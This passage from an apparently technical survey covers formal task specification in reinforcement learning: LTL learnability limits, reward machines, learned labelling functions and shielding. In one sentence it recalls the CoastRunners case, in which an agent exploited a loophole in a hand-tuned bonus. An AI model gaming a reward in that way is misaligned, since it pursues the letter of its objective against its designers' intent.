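For N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. For p = 0.000001 it is about 0.1 percent, so after the same 1,000 steps the agent will almost certainly still be guessing. Yang and colleagues turn this into a minimum number of steps, N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). To be right 95 percent of the time, an algorithm needs about 2,300 steps in the first case and 2.3 million in the second. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps is enough for every environment. Giving the agent a simulator in which it can try any action in any state doesn't help.

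The same construction covers the pendulum if "up" is true in g and h and false in q. The pendulum starts out balanced, and there are two ways to control it. One eventually locks it upright for good and the other eventually makes it fall, but they look identical until then. Yang and colleagues show that a similar construction exists for every formula outside the finitary class, because each such formula has an infinite run whose verdict could still change at any step.

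They also ran the algorithms of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on such environments. For F h, they tried five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and between 10 and 100,000 steps of experience. For each p, the probability of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 with more experience, but the amount of experience needed grew steeply as p fell. An agent in a new environment doesn't know p, so it can't tell how much experience it needs.

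The result concerns guarantees across all environments. In any particular environment with a fixed p, an algorithm can learn given enough experience, and the algorithms in the experiment did.

Alur and colleagues independently reached related results in the same year. They showed that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives ("never leave the safe states") or reachability objectives ("eventually reach a target"). They also showed that for some LTL formulas, no translation into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policy for all transition probabilities, even if the reward comes from an automaton with its own memory. The example of the two swings shows why it is hard to translate a formula without knowing those probabilities.

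### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way to recover a guarantee is to set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" is finitary, so it is learnable by the positive half of the theorem. Yang and colleagues note that plain LTL is clumsy for such objectives, because "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a formula with 100 terms. Researchers have designed more compact languages for them. But a deadline changes the task, since a pendulum controller that meets a 1,000-step specification may drop the pendulum at step 1,001.

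Another approach keeps the formula and assumes something about the environment. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) require the user to declare the smallest transition probability that can occur. If that is 0.001, the pair of environments above no longer rules out a guarantee, since p can't shrink below 0.001. Fu and Topcu's guarantee depends on a time horizon, which Yang and colleagues describe as the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state. Engineers may know such numbers for a machine they built. For a street full of pedestrians, the smallest transition probability would be little more than a guess, and the guarantee would be no more reliable than that.

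Littman and colleagues (2017) had already changed the meaning of the formula instead. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a random time limit with a fixed chance of expiring at every step. If that chance is 1 percent, the limit lasts 100 steps on average, and "eventually reach the goal" comes to mean "reach it before time runs out". A route that always reaches the goal after 200 steps would then satisfy the formula only about 13 percent of the time. Ashok and colleagues (2019) keep the formula's meaning but weaken the guarantee. Their algorithm works within a time budget and returns a policy with the best ε it can certify, which may be 1 and so guarantee nothing.

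Research on the subject continues. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), a paper on algorithms whose policies become optimal in the limit, cites a PAC algorithm for LTL objectives, a translation of LTL into average rewards that preserves optimal policies, and a 2024 paper with PAC guarantees for reachability. The theorem is proven, so these results must either depend on some further property of the environment or promise something other than a PAC guarantee in every environment.

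### Why discounted rewards escape

PAC algorithms do exist for discounted rewards, the mainstream objective, because discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, and everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most about 0.004. An algorithm can ignore those later steps and still be nearly optimal, so a discounted objective behaves much like a finitary one.

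Suppose the agent in either of the two environments earns 1 for every step it spends in h, with γ = 0.99. When p = 0.001, always choosing the right action is worth about 9, and the agent can identify that action within a few thousand steps. When p = 0.000001, the right action is worth only about 0.01, because the agent will probably reach h so late that the reward is discounted to almost nothing, and the wrong action is worth 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, both actions then count as near-optimal, so the algorithm meets its guarantee even if it chooses the wrong one.

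Under the formula F h, by contrast, the right action has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, however small p is. The discounted agent is no better at finding h, but the failure has a negligible effect on its objective. Objectives based on the average reward over an infinite run don't discount either, and Yang and colleagues note that they too lack guarantees without further assumptions.

### Does the theorem explain the low uptake?

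The theorem probably explains little of why formal specifications stayed marginal, because they were already marginal when it appeared in 2021. Researchers had noticed the underlying difficulty before then. Yang and colleagues cite papers from 2012, 2019 and 2020 that report slow learning for objectives without a deadline. Slow learning could well have put people off, but mainstream researchers also face it when a reward is rare, and they did not give up on rewards.

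The theorem rules out a guarantee that most practitioners already work without. The PAC algorithms for discounted rewards apply to environments with a finite number of states and actions. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, generally offers no such guarantee for any objective. A team that trains a robot with a hand-written reward judges the result by testing it, and could do the same with a temporal logic formula despite the theorem. The theorem also does not apply to most experiments, because they end after a set number of steps.

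The theorem most affects people who wanted a formula because they needed a guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles. These users could more easily justify an exact objective if it came with an equally exact guarantee about the learned policy, but in an unknown environment it doesn't. The theorem therefore weakens the best argument for the extra work of writing a formal specification.

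In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) offers a more practical explanation. According to Shao, existing methods that guarantee an optimal policy for LTL are impractical because nobody knows how to choose the parameters the guarantee depends on, and because the methods need too much experience. These problems are related to the theorem, since the parameters depend on unknown probabilities, but an engineer would run into both without knowing the theorem. Shao's own algorithm, designed to need less experience, had been tested only on three small standard problems, including a frozen lake and an office.

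### The largest tasks so far

Most of the early methods train one policy for one formula and must retrain for a new one. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains a single policy that can follow new formulas without further training. During training, the agent gets random sequences of subgoals, each with conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a condition it should have avoided. Given a new formula, DeepLTL builds the automaton and lists the paths through it that visit accepting states infinitely often. It then picks the path with the highest value according to the agent's own estimates. For example, if the task is to reach a green or a yellow zone without touching blue, and the green zone lies behind a blue one, the agent can head for yellow from the start.

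After 15 million training steps in each of three environments, DeepLTL completed 86 to 100 percent of runs on sixteen complex formulas, while an earlier method, LTL2Action, completed 7 to 100 percent. The environments were a seven-by-seven grid of letters, a simulated robot among coloured zones, and a flat world with overlapping regions.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) simplified the problem by showing the agent only its next subgoal. On three of its test formulas, this method had success rates of 96 to 100 percent, compared with 81 to 91 percent for DeepLTL. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the weakness of showing only the next subgoal. It changed the coloured-zone environment so that all green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple one. On three formulas that required the agent to plan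 for this, the one-subgoal method succeeded in 49 to 65 percent of runs. The paper's new method, StructLTL, looks ahead along the whole sequence and succeeded in 92 to 94 percent.

StructLTL also copes better when many propositions can be true at once. DeepLTL lists every acceptable combination of propositions, and with four propositions even "a and not c" covers four combinations. StructLTL replaces the list with the short formula. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a simulated warehouse, where one of the tasks is to pick up a crate and put it down in region B, without putting it down anywhere else on the way. In LTL this becomes:

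(crate → (crate U regionB)) U (crate and regionB and (regionB U (not crate and regionB)))

StructLTL completed this task in 95 percent of runs and DeepLTL in 67 percent.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), which builds on StructLTL, has the most demanding robot tasks. Its propositions contain numbers, such as the position an arm should move an object to, so the agent can't learn a separate meaning for each one. The table gives success rates for tasks that the agent can finish in a limited time.

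| Simulated environment | What the agent does | Extra guidance | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Carries crates and vases between regions | no | 80–99% | Jackermeier and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot | Walks between coloured zones | no | 94.9–99.7% | Cloete and colleagues |
| Two drones | Fly to positions in space, sometimes both at once | yes | 84.4–96.2% | Cloete and colleagues |
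| Robot arm | Picks up, moves and turns coloured cubes | yes | 75.7–97.1% | Cloete and colleagues |

All of these are simulations that supply the program with the truth value of each proposition. The robots also have help with movement. The four-legged robot's policy outputs a speed and direction, and a pretrained controller moves the legs.

An engineer writes the extra guidance by hand as a set of rough distance measures, one for each type of proposition. For "the arm holds the cube", the distance between the gripper and the cube is enough. The program turns these measures into a score Φ for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, so the agent gains a little whenever it gets closer. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the additions cancel over a whole run except for a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

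Without the guidance, success rates for the robot arm were close to zero. An agent that moves at random will almost never pick up the right cube and place it in the right spot at the right angle, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The formula defined success exactly, but Cloete and colleagues still had to write numerical hints by hand before the arm could learn the task.

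## Reward machines

Cloete and colleagues wrote their hints for the robot arm by hand. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had earlier looked for such guidance in the reward function. A programmer who rewards a robot for delivering coffee knows that it must first fetch the coffee and then take it to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept that an agent can't know its environment's transition probabilities in advance, but they see less reason to hide the reward function from it.

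"Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning" (ICML 2018) introduced the reward machine, a format for writing rewards that shows the learning agent the stages of a task. The 2022 journal version simplified the definition and added new algorithms and the first experiments with continuous control.

### The coffee task as a machine

A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of terminal states, which end the run. The function δ_u(u, σ) gives the next machine state, where σ is the set of propositions true after the current step. In a simple reward machine, δ_r(u, σ) is a number. In the general version, δ_r(u) is a reward function that applies while the machine is in state u, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

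In the running example, a robot on a grid must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break. The reward machine for this task needs only two states and a terminal state. Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward.

| Machine state | Robot reaches coffee | Robot reaches office | Robot steps on decoration | Any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
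| u₀: no coffee yet | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | end, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | u₁, 0 | end, 1 | end, 0 | u₁, 0 |

Ordinary Q-learning on the product states can solve this task, as it did for the robot that had to visit A and then B, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use it as their baseline. Their own algorithms also use the fact that the table shows what any event would have done in the other machine state.

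### How the algorithms use the structure

Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. The real experience is worth little: in state u₀, this move earned nothing. According to the table, the same move in state u₁ would have earned 1 and finished the task. The algorithm therefore adds a second, counterfactual experience with exactly that content, and Q-learning updates two entries instead of one. By the time the robot first finds coffee, it has already learned part of the route to the office. In general, each real step from s to s′ yields one update for every machine state ū:

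q(s, ū, a) moves towards r̄ + γ·max q(s′, ū′, a′)

Here r̄ and ū′ are the reward and the next state that the machine would have produced from ū. The invented experiences are accurate because the robot's movement across the floor doesn't depend on whether it carries coffee. For the same reason, the standard convergence proof for Q-learning still applies, and the method finds an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method adds two lines to the algorithm.

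The 2018 version kept a separate table or neural network for each machine state. The two versions behave identically with tables, but with neural networks the newer version needed a single network with three layers of 1,024 units to match the older version's separate networks, each with six layers of 64 units.

The hierarchical method instead splits the task along the reward machine's transitions. If the reward machine rewards delivering both coffee and mail, the method can train separate policies for subtasks such as "get coffee first" and "get mail first", while a higher-level policy chooses which to run. These small policies are easy to learn, but each is trained without regard to what follows its subtask. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The policy for getting coffee receives its bonus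 on reaching any coffee machine, so it goes to the nearer one, and the trip takes 15 steps instead of 9. The hierarchical method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even with a complete table and unlimited experience.

Automated shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, the same correction Cloete and colleagues used, but software calculates Φ from the machine alone. It treats the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can choose any event. With γ = 0.9, state u₁ then has a value of 1 and u₀ has a value of 0.9. Φ is the negative of these values, and 0 when the run ends. The robot now receives 0.09 for every uneventful step before it has coffee and 0.1 for every one after, which favours getting the coffee. It also receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, or 1 after, but this doesn't change the optimal policy. Shaping adds the same total to every run,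 0.9 when discounted to the start, and only a delivery adds more. Wandering forever without coffee, for example, also adds up to 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

As with ordinary Q-learning, these guarantees hold only for learning with tables.

### The experiments

In the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues set an agent four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, each without breaking a decoration. The agent switched tasks after every episode. Over 60 independent trials, counterfactual experiences quickly led to optimal behaviour on all four tasks and far outperformed the baseline. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. When the agent learned only the hardest task, the gap between counterfactual experiences and the baseline narrowed.

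The second grid resembled the game Minecraft. In its ten tasks, the agent gathered materials and made objects, such as a bridge from wood and iron, and the researchers ran six trials on each of ten random maps. Rewards were rarer here, and the gap grew so much that the researchers call plain Q-learning hopeless. The third environment, water world, is a box of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order. The balls' positions and speeds can't all be listed in a table, so the researchers used a neural network instead. Counterfactual experiences again gave the best policies across ten tasks and ten maps, with two trials per map. Shaping had improved both counterfactual experiences and the baseline in the grids, but it made every method worse in the ten-task water-world experiment.

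A "suboptimal" policy may be only slightly worse than the best one, but the 2018 paper used a measure that hid this. If the best policy finishes in 100 steps and the hierarchical one in 104, the hierarchical policy gets 96 percent of the best score under average reward per step. Under the 2018 paper's measure, which is based on discounted reward, it gets 66 percent at γ = 0.9 and 41 percent at γ = 0.8.

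The hardest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. It had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for large forces. By the end of training, the agent with counterfactual experiences completed about 9 laps on average over 20 runs, and the hierarchical agent completed about 6. The agent with counterfactual experiences learned to brake before each turning point, while the hierarchical agent ran at full speed to the point and overshot. Plain DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

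Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed a task to expose the weakness of their favoured method, counterfactual experiences. The cheetah had to reach one distant point, with a reward only on arrival and a chain of six machine states to mark its progress. Counterfactual experiences help when a step that is useless in the current machine state would have earned something in another, which rarely happened in this task. The hierarchical agent reached the point in under 90 steps. The agent using counterfactual experiences was unreliable and needed about 120 steps in some runs.

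The extra updates also take time. The table shows average running times.

| Experiment | Baseline | Counterfactual experiences | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
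| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |

With ten tasks, the algorithm generates experiences for every state of every task's machine, so in the Minecraft-like grid it takes about 38 times as long as the baseline. That is worthwhile for a physical robot, where each step takes time and causes wear. In a fast simulator, a researcher could use the same time to collect more ordinary experience, though even 30 million steps of it weren't enough for the cheetah's laps.

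### One format for many languages

Few people want to draw a state machine for every task. In 2019, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed reward machines as a common format into which software translates other languages. The user writes a formula or a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, and attaches a reward to it. A program converts this into an automaton, then adds the rewards to get a reward machine. For example, "make a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order, then using the factory" becomes:

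F(got_wood and F used_factory) and F(got_iron and F used_factory)

Translating reward languages into reward machines lets researchers use one set of learning algorithms for all of them and combine rewards written in different languages. Translators for many of these languages already existed. The translation covers LTL on finite runs, but not formulas such as `F G up`, whose truth can be determined only from an infinite run.

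Like any finite automaton, a reward machine also can't keep an unbounded count, and Toro Icarte and colleagues leave this to future work on agents with external memory. Many practical tasks have a natural limit on the count, so this restriction probably put off few users. The labelling function is a more serious obstacle.

### Who says that the robot has coffee?

The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the proposition "coffee" becomes true, and some program has to detect when that happens. Camacho and colleagues leave it to the programmer to choose the propositions and, where necessary, build the labelling function. For a robot with a camera, that means a reliable detector for every proposition in the task. Users must repeat this manual work for each environment and task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) blame it for the "poor applicability" of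 reward machines in widely used reinforcement learning software.

If the user has no labelling function, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows the raw transition to serve as the label. This satisfies the definition but loses the abstraction that labels are meant to provide. A robot that moves among 100 cells with four actions would have at least 400 labels, and with camera images almost every label would be new. Krug and Neider instead put formulas over the raw observation, such as a condition on position or speed, directly on the machine's transitions. Their agents matched existing reward machine methods using only the environment's standard output. Such a formula is easy to write if the observation contains the robot's coordinates but much harder if it contains only pixels.

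In another line of research, the agent learns the reward machine from its own runs. It records which propositions were true during each run and whether the run succeeded, and a solver searches for a small machine that fits all the records. If a new run contradicts the machine, the solver searches again. The user no longer has to design the states, but the method still depends on the labels, and a small machine can leave out something important. For example, if the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, "reach the office" fits every successful run, so the learned reward machine may not include coffee at all.

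### Noisy labels

Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy labels as an open problem in 2022. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, address it with a method called Prob-IRM. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of treating one state as certain. If a sensor gives a 65 percent chance that the robot has reached the coffee machine, the agent assigns about 65 percent to "has coffee" and 35 percent to "no coffee yet". When learning the machine, the solver can ignore some recorded runs, at a penalty, so that it doesn't add extra states to explain sensor errors.

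The Prob-IRM experiments used sensors with 100, 90 and 80 percent confidence in the office grid, on five sets of ten random maps, and in water world. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first item was noisy, except in tasks where the items could come in either order, when both item sensors were. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent given a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer to learn. An older method that treated its labels as correct worked with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

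With 80 percent detection confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, which is the number of steps in the "get gem" task in the Minecraft-like grid. Learning the reward machine requires some successful runs in which every label is correct, and these become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each of five detections has an 80 percent chance of being right, all five are right in about a third of runs, before counting false alarms.

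Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes. With these, even the agent that had the correct machine fell short of the best performance. In another example, a robot stays in one place, yet its belief that it has coffee rises from 65 to 96 percent in two steps because the update treats each repeated reading as new evidence. Prob-IRM tolerates bad labels, but the environment must still report without error whether each run reached its goal.

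### Learning what the symbols mean

If detectors can learn to recognise each proposition from examples, they can serve any task that combines those propositions. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, using an image-based grid with coloured shapes and a simulated robot environment with two drawers and three boxes. They labelled 5,000 random runs of 100 steps each in the grid, and 350 runs in which they steered the robot by hand. A network learned the labelling function from this data. The agent then trained on new reward machines using only the network's predictions of which propositions were true.

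In the grid, the agent always completed two of the tasks. It completed a third, which required visiting six objects in a partly fixed order, 94 percent of the time. When a network was instead trained on the same data to predict the rewards for these tasks directly, the agent using it never completed either of the tasks in which order mattered. The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although none of the recorded runs involved deliberately handling more than one. It did less well when it had to find and lift a green box that might be in a closed drawer, scoring 0.61 out of 1 on average.

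The robot also needed estimates, derived from the data, of how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. Li and colleagues combined these into a shaping reward. When the shaping used only the machine's states, much as in the automated version above, the robot scored zero on all three tasks.

The dataset is small by the standards of current robot learning, but its labels came from a hand-written labelling function, the component the method is meant to replace. Li and colleagues point out that human annotators could label the data instead. At one step per second, a person would need about 139 hours to label the 500,000 steps in the grid data alone, although labelling a well-chosen sample might be enough.

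Language models can take over other parts of the work. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer o3 English descriptions of the four grid tasks, with five attempts per task. GPT-4o wrote a correct machine every time for three of the tasks. The fourth task needs a machine with ten states and 18 transitions, and GPT-4o got one transition wrong in every attempt, which changed the reward. o3 wrote a correct machine in all 20 attempts. Models have improved a lot since, so writing the machine is unlikely to remain the hard part.

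In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the labelling function too, as Python code, from a task description and a picture of the environment. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could correct it. In three difficult grid tasks with keys and doors, an agent with the generated machine earned almost the full reward, while the other methods learned nothing. In a 3D Minecraft-like world, such an agent consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made very little progress. Each result is an average of three training runs.

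This took no labelled data, so it removes much of the work in simulated environments where code can read a variable that records whether a door is open. A camera image has no such variable. Creus Castanver and colleagues note that queries to another model could replace the code, but its answers would sometimes be wrong, which brings back the problem of noisy labels.

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues named learning a labelling function and a reward machine together as an open question. In April 2026, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay solved a version of this problem without any labels or rewards in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. They observe an agent that already performs the task. If it behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Given many such pairs, a solver finds a labelling function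 and a machine that agree with all of them.

The method needs a model of the environment and the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S|·u² steps suffice, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. For a grid of 100 cells and three machine states, that is 900 steps, and there are far too many possible histories of that length to enumerate. They therefore add a procedure that requests only the most useful extensions, and demonstrate it in grid worlds. Because the method requires an agent that already performs the task, it recovers an existing objective and doesn't help someone state a new one.

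### Were the gains a reason to switch?

Reward machines offer many researchers no benefit on the problems they already study. Any Markov reward fits into a reward machine with a single state, and the counterfactual method then produces only the real experience at each step, which makes it identical to ordinary Q-learning. The method helps only when a task has stages that the environment's state doesn't record, and it helped most when an agent had to learn several such tasks at once. The 2018 paper tested only this multitask case, which Toro Icarte and colleagues say led people to believe that the method worked for nothing else.

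The baselines also leave out the most obvious competitor, a reward hand-tuned by an experienced engineer, such as one based on the cheetah's speed in the right direction. Anyone who can write a detector for "has coffee" can also write a flag and a small bonus for it. The bonus might create the kind of loophole that the agent exploited in CoastRunners, whereas automated shaping provably preserves the optimal policy. But a researcher whose hand-tuned reward already works has little reason to replace it.

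Reward machines also became less appealing as standard algorithms changed. Counterfactual experiences require a learning method that can use actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen. PPO, a popular algorithm that Parac and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Creus Castanver and colleagues all use in at least some experiments, learns from the current policy's own actions. In that work, the reward machine still provides memory and intermediate rewards, but without counterfactual experiences, the technique behind the best results of 2022.

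Researchers have used reward machines as a language for generating tasks. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), written with an adviser from Google DeepMind, trains one agent on many combinations of grid layout and task, and tests it on 150 hand-designed problems. Most random combinations are impossible, such as opening a red door where there are no doors, and agents trained on them solve almost nothing. Because each task is a reward machine, software can make it slightly harder or easier by adding or removing a state, which keeps the agent on problems it can just about solve. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues defined the propositions themselves, in a simulator that contains every object's type, colour and position.

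## Shielding

Temporal logic rewards and reward machines determine the reward an agent receives. But an agent that is still learning has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and it can learn from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore proposed working out in advance which actions could lead to an unavoidable safety violation, and blocking only those. They adapted the idea from a 2015 paper by Bloem and others, who had used shields to enforce safety rules on conventional computer systems at run time.

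### Braking before the cliff

Their example is a car heading for a cliff. A fast car needs several steps to stop, so the shield has to intervene while the car is still well away from the edge. Blocking only the last move would be too late.

In an invented example, the car's speed ranges from 0 to 4 cells per step. At each step the agent raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, and the car then moves at the new speed. The road is icy, so a moving car may slide one cell further. The table shows how many free cells the car needs ahead of it to be sure of stopping.

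| Current speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cells needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

For example, a car at speed 3 brakes to 2 and then to 1 before it stops. If it slides each time, it covers 3 + 2 = 5 cells.

If the car is at speed 3 with 10 free cells ahead, accelerating could use up 5 cells and leave 5. Speed 4 requires 9, so the shield blocks it. Keeping the same speed could use up 4 cells and leave 6. Speed 3 requires only 5, so the shield allows it. If the car does slide, the shield blocks keeping the same speed at the next step, because the car might then have only 2 free cells left. The car would still be on the road, but the agent could no longer be sure of stopping it in time.

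### From a formula to a shield

Software can compute such a table from a formula. It first translates the formula into a safety automaton, which has one error state for violations. "Never go over the cliff" needs only one other state. A rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds needs extra states to count the seconds.

The engineer supplies the abstraction, a second automaton that describes which observations can follow each action. It can be crude and needs no probabilities, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. For the car, it consists of the rules about speed and sliding.

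The software then combines the two automata into a two-player safety game. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent picks the environment's response from those the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the safety automaton ever reaches its error state.

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the opponent does. The software finds it by working backwards from the losing states. At speed 2 with one free cell, even braking moves the car one cell, or two with a slide, so the opponent can push it over the edge. Speed 3 with four free cells is therefore also a losing state, because braking there may lead to speed 2 with one free cell. The search stops when it finds no more losing states. Könighofer and colleagues note in their review for *Communications of the ACM* that this takes time proportional to the size of the game.

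In every winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the opponent does. Such a shield guarantees safety, and Alshiekh and colleagues proved that it also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the real ice carries the car two extra cells per step instead of one, a car at speed 3 with five free cells goes over the cliff even if the agent brakes all the way. In the formal game, any environment response that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the software does not guard against it.

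Their fullest example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The software derived the 93-litre limit, which is not in the specification, from a game with 602 states.

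### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield is simple to add if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that was trained without a shield. But it can interfere with learning, because if the agent picks "accelerate" and the shield brakes instead, the algorithm may assign the resulting reward to the wrong action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

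When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm still needs a reward for the action the agent originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising that action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. With the same reward, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

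The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This preserves more of the agent's preferences and lets the algorithm update its estimates for several actions at once.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five environments on an ordinary computer.

| Environment | What the shield enforced | Computing time | Effect on learning |
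|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | Faster |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Faster; one version alone found the best path |
| Simulated car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | Faster; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | not stated | None |
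| Water tank | No overflow or running dry; no rapid switching | under 1 s | Same final policy, reached sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. In the 15×9 grid, the shielded agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones. A shield can therefore keep an agent safe but leave it with a mediocre policy if the engineer connects the two badly.

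These environments made the engineer's job easy. For both grids, the abstraction was an exact copy of the rules. In Seaquest, the agent received only screen images, but the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, without the sensors a real submarine would need to measure them.

### Accepting some risk

Sometimes no action is entirely safe. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If those aircraft can do anything, the drone can't rule out a collision, so the worst-case game has no winning region.

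Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the imaginary opponent with probabilities. For each action a, software computes val(a), the probability of a violation within a set number of steps if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as it can. The lowest such value among the available actions is optval. The shield allows a if

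δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a risk of 2 percent. The shield then allows any action with a risk of up to 4 percent. In a worse position, where the safest action carries a risk of 30 percent, it allows up to 60 percent. At least one action always remains available, so the agent never gets stuck. But if some action carries no risk at all, the rule blocks every action that carries any, however small, unless δ is 0.

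They tested the method on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots and avoids ghosts. They first learned how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, then computed risks over the next ten steps. The scores and wins are from 300 training games per maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Average score, without / with shield | Games won, without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
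| 17×6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 min | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 h | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man in ways that a ten-step forecast doesn't reveal in time. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had a shield only at the crossings nearest the exit. Its success rate rose from 16 percent with no shield to 31 percent with two shielded crossings and 71 percent with eight.

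Könighofer and colleagues describe a simpler rule that allows an action if its risk is below a fixed limit. They tested it with a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings while gusts pushed it off course. With limits of 3 and 5 percent, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield. It also did better than with a limit of zero, which forced it to fly all the way around the buildings.

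Neither rule limits the total risk over a whole run. Suppose a shortcut has a 5 percent chance of a crash, the limit is 5 percent, and the agent could avoid all risk afterwards. The shield allows the shortcut. If the agent survives, it is back in the same position, and the shield allows the shortcut again. Over 20 shortcuts, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) closes this gap with a risk budget, which becomes part of the state. The agent starts with the total risk it may take, and at every step it divides what is left among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current one, and a crash uses up a budget of 1. With a budget of 5 percent, the agent can take the shortcut once. If b is its remaining budget when it survives, then

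0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × b ≤ 0.05

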